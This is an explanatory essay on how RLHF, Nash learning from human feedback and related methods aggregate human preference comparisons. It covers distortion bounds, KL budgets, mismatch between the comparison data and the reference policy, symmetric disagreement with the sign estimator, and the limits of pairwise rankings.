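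3. One of those rivals is the best permitted policy, p*. Hence P(p, p*) is at least ½.
4. As in the proof for maximal lotteries, applying the lemma behind D(β) to this match gives 0 ≤ h × W(p) − k × W(p*), where h and k are again the two slopes of the logistic curve.

Therefore W(p*)/W(p) is at most h/k, which is D(β).

A set of permitted policies is convex if every random mixture of two of them is also permitted. If the set is not convex, there may be no unbeaten policy. For example, if the only permitted policies were always producing X, always producing Y and always producing Z, and majority preferences formed the circle described earlier, each policy would be beaten by one of the others. The set of policies within the KL limit is convex because the divergence of a mixture is never more than the average of the divergences of its parts. As Gölz and colleagues point out, the proof uses no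 other property of KL divergence, so it also covers other convex limits, such as one based on chi-squared divergence.

The argument treats each prompt separately and assumes that the model can represent the policy it needs and that win rates are known exactly. In the example with R, S and T, NLHF has to learn that R beats S, but only one comparison in 401 is between them. Collecting 23 of these, roughly enough for R's lead to equal two standard errors, would take about 9,000 comparisons in total. The finite-data guarantee is therefore weaker when some outputs rarely appear.

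The choice between NLHF and RLHF matters only when no single reward function can fit the comparisons. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that the two methods give the same policy if the strength of preference between any two outputs is the sum of a separate term for each output.

### From a fixed budget to a penalty

These results also apply to the penalty that most developers use instead of a fixed budget. Suppose training with a penalty returns a policy p whose divergence is 0.8. If another policy with a divergence of 0.8 or less had a higher reward, it would also have a higher reward after the penalty, and training would have returned it instead. So p is also the best policy for a fixed budget of 0.8.

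In NLHF the penalty applies to both players, and Halpern and colleagues note that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The same reasoning applies, because if a rival diverges no more from the reference than the equilibrium policy does, its penalty is no larger, so it can't win more than half of the comparisons against that policy. Penalized NLHF therefore achieves at least 1/D(β) of the best average utility among policies no farther from the reference than its own.

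This benchmark depends on the result. If the penalty is so heavy that training leaves the reference policy unchanged, the loss is a perfect 1, since no other policy has zero divergence, yet evaluators gain nothing. Gölz and colleagues' definition avoids this by fixing the budget in advance. Even then, distortion doesn't count what evaluators lose because of the budget. In the example, NLHF does as well as the budget allows by picking R, but R averages 0.194 while T averages 0.97.

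### The defense of RLHF

Oko and colleagues accept that the exponential loss can happen, but argue that it comes from a mismatch between the distribution that supplies outputs for comparison and the reference policy, not from RLHF. They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the log of the ratio between an output's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If no output is more than ten times as likely under one as under the other, B is ln 10, or about 2.3.

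Oko and colleagues analyze several strengths of the KL penalty. In a regime they consider representative, the worst loss is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, and no tighter bound is possible there. When the distributions match, the loss is of order β, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. They prove this for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how high or low fitted rewards can go. Without a limit, an output that happened to win all its comparisons would get an infinite reward.

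The two papers are consistent because the exponential example requires an enormous mismatch. In the full proof by Gölz and colleagues, the reference probability of T is below e^(−2/η), where η is at most e^(−β). The log ratio is therefore at least about 2e^β, or 297 at β = 5. A bound of order βB allows an exponential loss when B is also exponential in β.

The example with R, S and T shows how much this matters. With a KL budget of 1 and no clipping, the loss depends on T's reference probability as follows:

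| Reference probability of T | Log ratio for T | Share of T in RLHF's policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 21 | 5.9% | 1.4 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 69 | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| 10⁻¹²⁹ | 297 | 0.1% | 5.8 |
| Approaching zero | Unlimited | 0% | 6.5 |

When T has a one-in-a-billion chance, RLHF rightly uses most of its budget to produce T more often. The error about R and S hardly matters until T is almost unreachable. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* likewise describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

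But a log ratio in the hundreds is less unusual than a probability of 10⁻¹²⁹ suggests, because a language model writes an answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the log ratios of the tokens add up. If another model writes a 600-token answer whose tokens are on average 1.65 times as likely under that model as under the reference policy, the answer's log ratio is 600 × ln 1.65, or about 300. This overstates the problem if the reference policy can easily write an equally good answer in different words, because the two texts could count as the same output. The theory doesn't specify how to group texts this way, and B could be small or huge depending on the grouping.

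Matching the distributions also doesn't help if the pairs are badly chosen. In the chain of comparisons, the outputs appear about equally often, except the two at the ends, which appear half as often. With a uniform reference policy, then, no output's log ratio is much larger than ln 2 in absolute value. Plain RLHF's loss is still unbounded, because it depends on which outputs are compared with each other as well as how often each one appears. To get the protection of a small B, a developer should draw both outputs in each pair independently from the reference policy.

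### Who bears the loss

A ratio of averages doesn't show which people lost utility through training. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work this out for each person in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Like Ge and colleagues, they assume that utility comes from features that outputs share, but they let people dislike features and don't limit how strongly anyone cares. They consider a model that chooses between two outputs at a time, and measure each person's gain relative to a coin toss.

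The model's "impact" is a list of how much more of each feature it delivers than a coin toss would. A person's gain is the inner product of this list with their weights on the features, so the same impact can help one person and hurt another, and total welfare is linear in the impact.

In this framework, if training and deployment involve the same questions, RLHF's impact is the average of the impacts that each evaluator's choices would have produced alone, weighted by that evaluator's share of the comparisons. If choices are also perfectly consistent, RLHF has the same average impact as picking an evaluator at random for each question and following their choice, according to Wojtowicz and colleagues.

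The question about the two medicines shows how this affects people with a lot at stake. With the original utilities (1 for those who like the short answer A and 1,000 for those who need the detailed answer B) and β = 1, those who need B pick it practically every time, while the others pick A 73% of the time. If both groups answer equally many comparisons, a model fitted to all of them predicts that B is picked 63% of the time. If those who like A answer three times as many comparisons as those who need B, this falls to 45%. A policy trained to maximize the fitted reward without a budget would then always give the short answer, although B still has 1,000 times the average utility of A.

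The most an evaluator can do in a comparison is pick the same output every time, however much is at stake for them. The people who answer the most comparisons therefore gain influence that people with more at stake can't match. All the guarantees above assume that the evaluators represent the people whose utility counts, so the guarantees don't cover a group that supplies too few of the comparisons.

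Because gains are linear in the impact, a developer can also maximize the average gain while limiting how much any person or group loses. This requires estimating each person's or group's weights, and a pool of anonymous comparisons doesn't provide those estimates.

### A guarantee for every group at once

NLHF's guarantee applies to the whole population, so a subgroup can still do badly. In the example with R, S and T, NLHF gives everyone R, including the three evaluators who want S and get no value from R. If the system could identify those three, it could give them S and everyone else R, raising the average from 0.194 to 0.224.

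Brodkey and colleagues published a method for doing this in October 2026. It requires the developer to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, for instance from account settings. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF on each of them. But a user who is a beginner, a parent and a night-shift worker still has to receive one lottery. Treating each combination of memberships as its own group would work in principle, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with very little data.

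Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead maintains a lottery and a weight for every named group:

1. When a user arrives, GLHF mixes the lotteries of all the groups that the user belongs to, using the groups' weights and learning rates.
2. The user compares an output from this mixture with another output chosen at random.
3. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery toward the winner and away from the loser, then moves it back within the KL budget if necessary.
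4. A group gains weight if the comparison suggests that its own lottery would have beaten the mixture, and loses weight if not.
5. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

For each group, Brodkey and colleagues give an upper bound on how much any permitted fixed lottery can outperform the final policy, averaged over the group's members. The bound shrinks as the group supplies more comparisons and grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Drawing one output from the current mixture also reduces the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. With 100 outputs, that number is proportional to 99, rather than to 4,950 when the method picks pairs uniformly at random.

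The proof of NLHF's factor then applies within each group, with the group's own best fixed lottery as the rival. The final policy loses to that lottery by at most a small error. As the error vanishes, every group gets at least 1/D(β) of its own best average, even though the groups overlap. With four outputs, six groups, a KL budget of 0.5 and 95% confidence, a group that makes up a fifth of users needs nearly 200,000 comparisons from its members before the proven bound on the error falls to 10 percentage points. In experiments, the method worked well with a few thousand respondents.

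The guarantee improves when members of a group want the same thing. To see why, replace each person's utility for an output with a shortfall, which is the utility of their favorite output minus the utility of this one. Differences between outputs keep their size, and shortfalls also lie between 0 and 1, so the lemma still applies. It now implies, apart from the comparison error, that

average shortfall of the policy ≤ D(β) × average shortfall of the group's best lottery

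If all members of the group have the same favorite and the budget permits always producing it, the best lottery has a shortfall of zero, so the policy's shortfall is also zero and the loss is a factor of 1. Approximate agreement helps too. Suppose β is 5, members' favorites are worth 0.9 on average, and the best single lottery gives them 0.85. The policy's shortfall is at most 2.53 × 0.05, or about 0.13, so its average utility is at least 0.77. The loss is then at most 1.10, well below the general factor of 2.53.

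If we measure from each person's favorite, we also don't have to decide what a utility of zero means. The same inequality holds for ordinary NLHF if we treat the whole population as one group, but people in a large, varied population rarely share a favorite.

The KL budget can remove this improvement. The 97 evaluators in the example all like T best, but if the reference policy almost never produces T, the budget may allow almost none of it. Suppose their best lottery then gives them only 0.2, a shortfall of 0.8. Multiplying that by 2.53 gives more than 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing, and grouping evaluators by what they like adds nothing to the general factor.

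### What to measure in training runs

Whether RLHF's worst cases matter in practice depends on quantities that developers could measure. The first is the mismatch B. A developer who has the reference policy and the models that wrote the compared outputs can compute each output's probability under both. The calculation should use the full log ratios. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies training that truncates the log ratios in the KL penalty, and finds that the resulting bias can remain however much data there is. The bias is largest when the policy often produces outputs with extreme ratios, the outputs B is meant to reveal. The paper also separates mismatch in prompts from mismatch in policies, as developers should, because the bounds here concern outputs for a single prompt.

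The developer should also record how the pairs were formed. Pairs of outputs drawn independently from the reference policy meet the conditions under which RLHF does well, but comparisons reused from other models or made between successive versions of the same model may not.

β is harder to measure. Because the largest utility gap is at most 1, β is at least as large as the log-odds of any evaluator's choice between two outputs. An evaluator who is 99% reliable on some pair, as in the earlier example, therefore shows only that β is at least 4.6. An upper limit is more difficult to establish, since an evaluator who never changes their answer is compatible with any larger β, and people may repeat an answer because they remember it.

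Finally, the budget has to be tight enough to matter. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty, and regularization in newer tool-using models limits drift from the sampling distribution instead of the reference model. That training usually gets its rewards from automatic checks, so it is weak evidence about evaluators' utilities. If a developer dropped the penalty from RLHF too, and the draws were independent, RLHF's loss would stay within the D(β)² bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for the Borda rule. At β = 5, that bound is about 6.42, compared with 2.53 for NLHF.

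## When symmetric disagreement lets majorities reveal the average

RLHF and NLHF can both fall short of the best average utility because, as Brodkey and colleagues note, comparisons alone may not identify it. Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that evaluators disagree symmetrically around the average, so the output most of them prefer in any pair has the higher average utility. The developer doesn't need to know the sharpness β or where zero lies on the utility scale.

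### How the reward fit discounts strong preferences

Aouad and colleagues begin with two types of evaluator and two outputs, F and G. Suppose 70% of evaluators prefer F by a utility gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer G by a gap of M. With β = 1, F's win rate is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−M) = 0.512 + 0.3 × σ(−M)

where σ is the logistic function, as before. The second term is never negative, so F wins more than 51% of comparisons however large M is, and the fitted reward always favors F. But F's average utility exceeds G's by 0.7 − 0.3M, which is negative once M is above 2.33. If M is 1,000, F is worse by 299 on average and still gets the higher reward. The same happens whenever the mild supporters make up more than 68.4% of the population.

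The opponents have so little effect because the most they can do is never pick F. When outputs share features, we can calculate how much influence each evaluator loses this way. Let aᵢ be evaluator i's list of weights on the features, which may now be negative, and let sᵢ be its length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Suppose the differences in features between paired outputs follow a standard normal distribution. Setting the derivative of the RLHF loss to zero then gives fitted weights that are proportional to

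average over evaluators of w(sᵢ) × aᵢ, where w(s) = E[σ′(s × Z)]

Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, Z is a standard normal variable and E is the expected value. The weight w falls as s grows, whereas the true average would give everyone the same w. This happens because evaluators with firm preferences are usually on the flat part of the curve. For an evaluator with s = 1, w is 0.207, and for one with s = 10, who cares ten times as much, it is 0.039. The second evaluator therefore affects the fit only 1.9 times as much as the first, and this ratio would barely rise however large s became.

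This can distort the result even when disagreement is symmetric. In another example from Aouad and colleagues, half the evaluators have weights (2, −1) on two features and the other half have (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), which gives the second feature no weight. The fit discounts the first group, which has stronger preferences, and so gives the second feature a positive weight. The fitted weights point about 13 degrees from the true average, which puts 7% of pairs in the wrong order.

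### Why the majority and the average agree

Let gᵢ = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) be evaluator i's utility gap between outputs x and y, and let ḡ be the average gap. Symmetry means that for every evaluator with a gap of ḡ + e there is another with a gap of ḡ − e. The proof takes such evaluators in pairs:

1. With β = 1, the two pick x with an average probability of ½ × [σ(ḡ + e) + σ(ḡ − e)].
2. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), we can replace σ(ḡ − e) with 1 − σ(e − ḡ). The pair's average probability then exceeds ½ by ½ × [σ(e + ḡ) − σ(e − ḡ)].
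3. The logistic curve always rises, so this excess is positive if ḡ is positive, negative if ḡ is negative, and zero if ḡ is zero.
4. The same is true of every pair of evaluators, so x wins a majority exactly when its average utility is higher.

For example, suppose the average gap is 1 and two evaluators have gaps of 4 and −2. The first picks x 98.2% of the time and the second 11.9%, for an average of 55.1%.

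The proof works for any rising curve that treats the two outputs alike, not just the Bradley-Terry model. Evaluators may differ in sharpness as long as sharpness is unrelated to the direction in which they deviate. If evaluators never make mistakes, the majority's choice shows the sign of the median gap, and under symmetry the median gap equals the average gap. The guarantee from noisy comparisons disappeared in that case.

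Developers can look for evidence against symmetry by checking whether majority preferences form a cycle. Average utilities can't form a cycle, so under symmetry majorities can't either. The 100 evaluators whose majorities preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X therefore can't have symmetric preferences on all three pairs. But the absence of a cycle doesn't establish symmetry, and two outputs, as in the example with F and G, can't form one.

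### The sign estimator

Most pairs of outputs appear in the data once or never, so a developer can't count votes on each pair. The sign estimator instead fits a score function, as RLHF does, but with a different loss. RLHF's cross-entropy loss penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. The sign estimator's classification loss counts how often the higher-scoring output lost the comparison.

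The evaluators whose majorities ran in a circle show the difference. RLHF ranks the outputs Y, X, Z, an order that predicts only 50% of the comparisons correctly if each pair comes up equally often. The order X, Y, Z predicts 60%, more than any other, so the classification loss selects it. (The cycle rules out symmetry here, so neither order comes with a guarantee.)

When symmetry holds, the majority's choice is the best possible prediction for every pair. A score equal to average utility always predicts that choice, so it minimizes classification loss. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with linear utilities, the minimizer is unique up to a common scaling factor if the pairs include small differences in every direction. The scaling factor doesn't matter under a KL budget, because multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the best permitted policy unchanged. Without linearity, the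 method may recover only the order of the outputs, which is enough to choose a single output but not to decide how much of the budget to use on each improvement.

Economists have long used the same idea to study choices between two options. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Charles Manski's 1975 maximum score method, which requires only that the error in each choice have a median of zero. Symmetric disagreement satisfies that condition if we treat each evaluator's deviation from the average as part of the error.

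The method needs a lot of data. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true weights shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed at the usual n^(−1/2) rate. Their bound also grows with the number of features and holds only if a minimum share of evaluators is close to the average in every direction.

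Training is harder too, because the classification loss stays flat until a prediction changes and then jumps. Finding its exact minimum is NP-hard in general. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump with the smooth curve 2σ(λt) − 1, where t is the difference between the two scores. They start with λ = 1 and raise it 2% at a time to 15, which brings the curve closer to a step.

Liu and colleagues show that smooth losses that are easier to minimize, including the logistic loss used in RLHF, can sometimes recover the same weights at the faster rate. They require, among other conditions, that win rates depend only on the average gap, but this fails when evaluators vary. In the two-feature example, outputs that differ by (1, 0) and outputs that differ by (1, 1) both have an average gap of 1, but the win rates are 69% and 73%.

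### A test on simulated evaluators

To measure the error, researchers need the true average utility, which ordinary comparison data don't contain. Aouad and colleagues therefore simulated evaluators with "digital twins", language models prompted to answer as particular people would. They chose 200 people from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 US respondents who each answered over 500 questions. For each person, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of the survey answers and asked which of two assistant responses that person would find more helpful. The 43,834 pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

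The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer. From these probabilities they fitted 2,880 feature weights for each twin and treated the average of the 200 lists of weights as the truth. They then drew simulated choices and gave both methods only those.

| With 200,000 comparisons | RLHF | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ordered differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |

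Aouad and colleagues also tried sorting evaluators into two, three or five groups and fitting a reward for each. Using two groups improved on RLHF, but using three or five did worse than using two. The sign estimator beat them all without using any information about who gave which answer. Its advantage grew when the researchers increased the variance of the twins' deviations twelvefold. RLHF then disagreed with the true average on 18% of pairs and the sign estimator on 11%.

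The improvement is substantial, even though the twins' preferences don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. But 41 degrees is still a large error, and a disagreement rate doesn't measure how much utility is lost. The eight percent of pairs in the wrong order could be mostly near-ties, or could include a few serious mistakes.

The twins are also an imperfect stand-in for people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from the same panel and compared their answers with their twins'. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between person and twin was about 0.20. People's own answers are noisy, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that this limits how well any twin can match them. But the twins' answers were also, on average, closer to those of the same model with no personal information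 than to those of the people they represented, which noise doesn't explain.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Symmetry is most likely to fail when a few people feel very differently from everyone else, and twins that stay close to a generic answer may leave those people out. Increasing the variance of the twins' deviations doesn't fix this, because it stretches the distribution without changing its shape, so a symmetric population stays symmetric.

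The simulation shows that the sign estimator can work better than RLHF on a varied population with known utilities, but not that real evaluators' preferences are close to symmetric. A later version of the paper reports better predictions on real human-feedback data. This is evidence that the method trains well, but a method designed to predict choices could predict them well whether or not the majority agrees with the average.

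### Where disagreement is lopsided

The example with F and G violates symmetry. If M is 10, the average gap is −2.3. The supporters of F are 3.3 above that average and the opponents are 7.7 below it, with nobody 7.7 above to balance them. Majority choice also fails, because F wins 51% of noisy comparisons and 70% if nobody makes mistakes. With only two outputs, the reward fit reproduces the majority's choice, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as RLHF. The sign estimator corrects the distortion from fitting a single curve to many pairs, but it can't recover how strongly an outvoted minority objects.

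The fifty people who take two medicines and the fifty who like brevity satisfy symmetry, because two groups of equal size are always equally far from their midpoint. The majority therefore chooses the detailed answer, but the margin can be tiny. If those who like brevity pick the short answer 99.3% of the time, the detailed one wins 50.3% of comparisons, and it takes about 22,000 comparisons for that lead to equal one standard error. If 51 people like brevity and 49 take two medicines, as in the earlier split, the short answer wins.

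Of the evaluators, 99 slightly preferred the peanut noodles to the pasta, and one preferred the pasta by 999. To balance that person, someone else would have to prefer the noodles by about 979, but hardly anyone gains that much from a recipe. Harmful outputs often follow this pattern, because they save most users a little effort while a few people lose their health or savings. Preferences about length or formality are more plausibly symmetric, since people who want a long answer may roughly balance those who dislike one.

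Studies of harm ratings give some reason to expect skew. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), diverse raters judged AI-generated images, and "Not harmful" was the most common answer to a question about why an image might be harmful. If most people choose the bottom of a harm scale, everyone who disagrees must choose a higher rating. But these answers are pooled over many images, so they don't show how opinions of any one image are distributed.

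The people who see more harm also differ systematically from other evaluators. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people and found that traits such as experience of toxicity helped explain their disagreements. *DisaBench* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people close to a social group judge harms to that group as more severe. If the group is a small share of evaluators, its strong objections form a tail on one side of the distribution. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cautions that majority-vote labels can mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it.

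The same problem arises in public finance. H. R. Bowen showed that majority voting provides an efficient amount of a public good if voters pay equal shares of the tax and the values they put on a little more of the good are symmetrically distributed. According to *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, these conditions are unlikely to hold where income is asymmetrically distributed.

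A large majority can show which output has the higher average utility under a weaker assumption. If the utility gaps follow a log-concave distribution, which may be skewed but has a single peak and tails that shrink at least exponentially, the output with the higher average wins at least 1/e, or about 37%, of comparisons. An output that wins more than about 63% must therefore have the higher average. This result also holds with Bradley-Terry errors if everyone has the same β. It doesn't cover F and G or the noodles, because the evaluators in those examples form two separate clusters.

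Another approach is to record how long each choice takes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that an evaluator gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so a larger utility gap leads to a faster decision. In the example with F and G, if M is 10, the opponents of F would decide in about a fifth of the time its supporters take. They derive a weight for each response time that makes the weighted choices average out to the true average utility gap. This works for any distribution of preferences, even with one anonymous choice per person.

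But the method requires everyone to have the same threshold, which amounts to assuming a common β. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, and the time spent reading a long answer could hide differences in decision time. People who take the two medicines and can't tell which answer is correct would also decide slowly, so the method would treat them as nearly indifferent.

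## The case that rankings are the wrong data even for one evaluator

The sign estimator and the methods before it are designed to handle disagreement between evaluators. Whitfill and Slocum argued in August 2025 that comparisons are not enough even when nobody disagrees. They consider a single set of preferences, which they interpret as the developer's own, and prove that no method using only comparisons of outputs can always find the best policy.

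### Lotteries that a ranking can't compare

Suppose an evaluator ranks three outputs, A, B and C, from best to worst. One policy always produces B, and another produces A half the time and C half the time. The ranking doesn't determine which policy the evaluator would prefer. If the evaluator's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, the first policy is better, because it gives 9 and the second gives 5 on average. If the utilities are 10, 1 and 0, the second policy is better, because it still averages 5 and the first gives only 1.

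A ranking does settle some comparisons between lotteries. The average utility of any lottery over the three outputs is

u(C) + P(A or B) × [u(B) − u(C)] + P(A) × [u(A) − u(B)]

We know from the ranking that both differences in brackets are positive, but not how large they are. From the ranking alone, we can therefore be certain that one lottery is better only if it gives at least as high a chance of A and at least as high a chance of A or B, with at least one of the two strictly higher. Economists call this relation stochastic dominance. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (Heo, Manjunath and Alva, 2024) explains that one lottery dominates another exactly when every utility function that fits the ranking gives it a higher average utility.

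*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) gives an example with three lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Third | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% |

The second lottery dominates the first. The third gives the best chance of A but also the highest risk of C, so a ranking of A, B and C isn't enough to compare it with the other two. It beats the second only if the gap in value between A and B is more than twice the gap between B and C.

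Pairs of lotteries in which neither dominates the other become more common as the list of outputs grows. If we draw two lotteries over m outputs uniformly at random, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/m, which is two thirds for three outputs and 2% for a hundred.

If the developer could choose any lottery, none of this would matter for one evaluator and one prompt, because always producing A dominates everything else. A KL budget can rule that policy out. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and the budget is 0.3. The best permitted policy then depends on the utilities:

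| Evaluator's utilities for A, B and C | Best permitted policy (A, B, C) | Average utility from it | Average utility from the other row's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 55.4%, 41.5%, 3.1% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 71.2%, 15.6%, 13.2% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Both evaluators submit the same ranking, and neither policy dominates the other. A developer with only the ranking can discard dominated policies but can't rule out either of these two, and either could be the wrong one. Heo and colleagues warn of the same problem when a planner allocates objects by lottery. An undominated plan is efficient for some utilities that fit the rankings, but perhaps not for people's actual utilities.

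### One evaluator and two prompts

The problem gets worse with several prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, Model 1 corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 to the evaluator. Model 2 has better spelling and style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 per prompt. Model 2 wins two of the three comparisons, although Model 1 is better overall by 99.6.

Their theorem assumes that preferences over whole models satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so a model's value is the sum over prompts of the average utility of its outputs. The proof takes four steps:

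1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 is better on a medical prompt and Model 2 is better on a style prompt. The developer can release only one of them.
2. Imagine two possible evaluators who rank the outputs identically for every prompt. The first cares more about the medical prompt and prefers Model 1. The second cares more about the style prompt and prefers Model 2.
3. However many comparisons the developer collects, either evaluator would give the same replies.
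4. A method that has only these replies must return the same model in both cases, and for one of the evaluators that is the worse model.

The proof doesn't depend on how the method works, so it covers RLHF, DPO and any other method that uses the same data. It also doesn't require aggregating across evaluators, since the developer faces only one and doesn't know which of the two possible evaluators it is.

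This is the same problem as the even split between two outputs, with prompts in place of evaluators. The best model's utility can be arbitrarily many times that of whichever model the developer releases, while tossing a coin between them guarantees half of the best utility on average. The earlier remedies also apply here, with the same weaknesses. A developer could put all prompts on a common scale by giving each the same total utility, but then the medical error would count no more than the spelling. The developer can observe how often each prompt comes up, which is part of its importance, but not how much is at stake each time.

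Whitfill and Slocum also prove that preferences over models determine the utilities except for one multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. The constants don't affect which model is best, so the developer doesn't have to decide what a utility of zero means. But rankings would fit equally well if each prompt had its own multiplier, and the choice between Model 1 and Model 2 depends on those multipliers.

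The theorem matters only if developers have to trade one prompt against another. If a model could give the best output for every prompt, rankings would be enough. To show that trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This suggests trade-offs but doesn't prove them, because the loss on an example can also rise when its label is wrong or when training generalizes badly, and a larger model might have improved on all of them.

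Even a perfect learner has to make trade-offs under a KL budget. Suppose a medical prompt and a style prompt each have two candidate outputs, which the reference policy produces equally often. The total budget is ln 2, enough to make the better output certain on one prompt. If the evaluator always picks the better output on both prompts, the developer has no reason, based on the comparisons, to treat the prompts differently. Splitting the budget equally raises the probability of the better output to 89% on each prompt, so the model still produces the worse medical output 11% of the time. If the better output is worth 100 more than the other on the medical prompt but only 0.2 more on the style prompt, using almost all of the budget on the medical prompt would be much better.

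### How often and how much

RLHF infers the size of a preference from how often an output wins, but Whitfill and Slocum object that the win rate doesn't show how much an improvement matters. Evaluators nearly always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and they nearly always prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model would then treat the two improvements as equally large.

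In principle, win rates can still reflect the difference in value under the model. If the spelling fix wins 99% of the time and the medical correction is worth 500 times as much, the correction should lose about once in 10⁹⁹⁸ comparisons. No dataset is large enough to measure that rate, and evaluators click the wrong button far more often. If the correction won 99.9% of the time in practice, its fitted gap would be only 1.5 times the gap for the spelling fix, rather than 500 times.

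How often people choose an answer can also understate how much the choice matters, as with the people who couldn't tell which answer about their medicines was correct. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) studies models in which choice rates depend on both the utility difference and the difficulty of the comparison. In them, a lopsided choice rate points to a larger utility gap when the comparison is hard than when it is easy. A researcher who knows which comparisons are harder can sometimes show that no utilities fit the choices, but preference datasets rarely include difficulty.

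Even one person can hesitate over a choice for different reasons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes a clear preference from two kinds of indecision: being torn over something morally weighty, and finding the stakes too low to care. A forced choice records the same reply in all three cases. Repeating the question could reveal the indecision, but a person who is torn and a person who doesn't care might both split their answers evenly.

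In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues had already worked out what unlimited data of different kinds can reveal about one person's rewards. In their setting, where an agent takes a sequence of actions, comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors also reveal the size of the differences. Error-free comparisons reveal only an order, which isn't enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Skalse and colleagues caution that learning the size relies very heavily on the exact form of the errors. Choices between lotteries can reveal the size without errors. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, then B's value lies nine tenths of the way from C's to A's.

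The theorem applies to comparisons of single outputs for the same prompt, so a developer could avoid it by asking people to compare lotteries or whole models. But Whitfill and Slocum note that an evaluator might need weeks to decide between two whole models.

Gölz and colleagues give the best defense of ordinary comparisons. Their bound on the loss from noisy choices, D(β), also covers choosing between models when prompts arrive at random. Utility is then averaged over prompts as well as evaluators, so the bound holds for one evaluator with many prompts. The bound doesn't contradict the theorem, because a method can fail to find the best model and still lose only a limited factor in average utility, which is at most 2.53 at β = 5.

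In the medical example, the reply works if the evaluator chooses between styles almost at random, but not if they reliably pick the better one. Suppose the utilities are rescaled so that the medical correction is worth 1 and each style improvement 0.002. If β is 5, the evaluator picks the better style only 50.25% of the time, so Model 1 wins 66% of all comparisons and the developer correctly releases it. But if the evaluator picks the better style 99% of the time, β must be about 2,300. Model 1 then wins only about a third of comparisons, and the guarantee allows a loss of a factor of 1,150.

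The dispute therefore depends on whether evaluators hesitate over trivial improvements in practice. Whitfill and Slocum offer the spelling mistake as a thought experiment and don't measure how often people pick each version. Their evaluators agreed on only about 67% of a small test set, so near-certain choices are probably not the norm, although that figure reflects differences in taste as well as hesitation. The reply seems fairly strong for subtle differences in wording and weak for mistakes that are obvious but unimportant.

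A different reply is that the worst case may be rare. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes that the utilities of outputs are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K, no policy can then gain more than σ√(2K) over the reference policy on average. When the budget is large, error-free comparisons, which reveal only order, are enough to get close to this limit. Knowing the exact utilities would therefore hardly improve the result, although the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with K.

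Rankings work so well in this model because the best of many similar draws is reliably good. The model also assumes that every prompt has the same spread of utilities, so no prompt has more at stake than another and the difficulty that Whitfill and Slocum raise does not arise. That assumption is reasonable for choosing among many answers to similar questions, but not for a system that answers questions about both limericks and drug doses.

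### Asking what an improvement is worth

To learn the missing multipliers, Whitfill and Slocum ask evaluators for their willingness to pay. An evaluator reads two outputs, picks the better one, and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. A rating from 1 to 5 wouldn't work because a 5 isn't worth five times as much as a 1, whereas $5 is worth five times as much as $1 if the value of a dollar stays the same.

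Training then changes very little. DPO raises the implied rewards of preferred outputs. The cardinal version, CDPO, instead trains the policy to minimize the squared error between the stated payment and the difference in the two outputs' implied rewards. The corresponding version of RLHF fits the reward model to payments in the same way. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this always finds the best permitted model if the payments are accurate and cover every pair of outputs.

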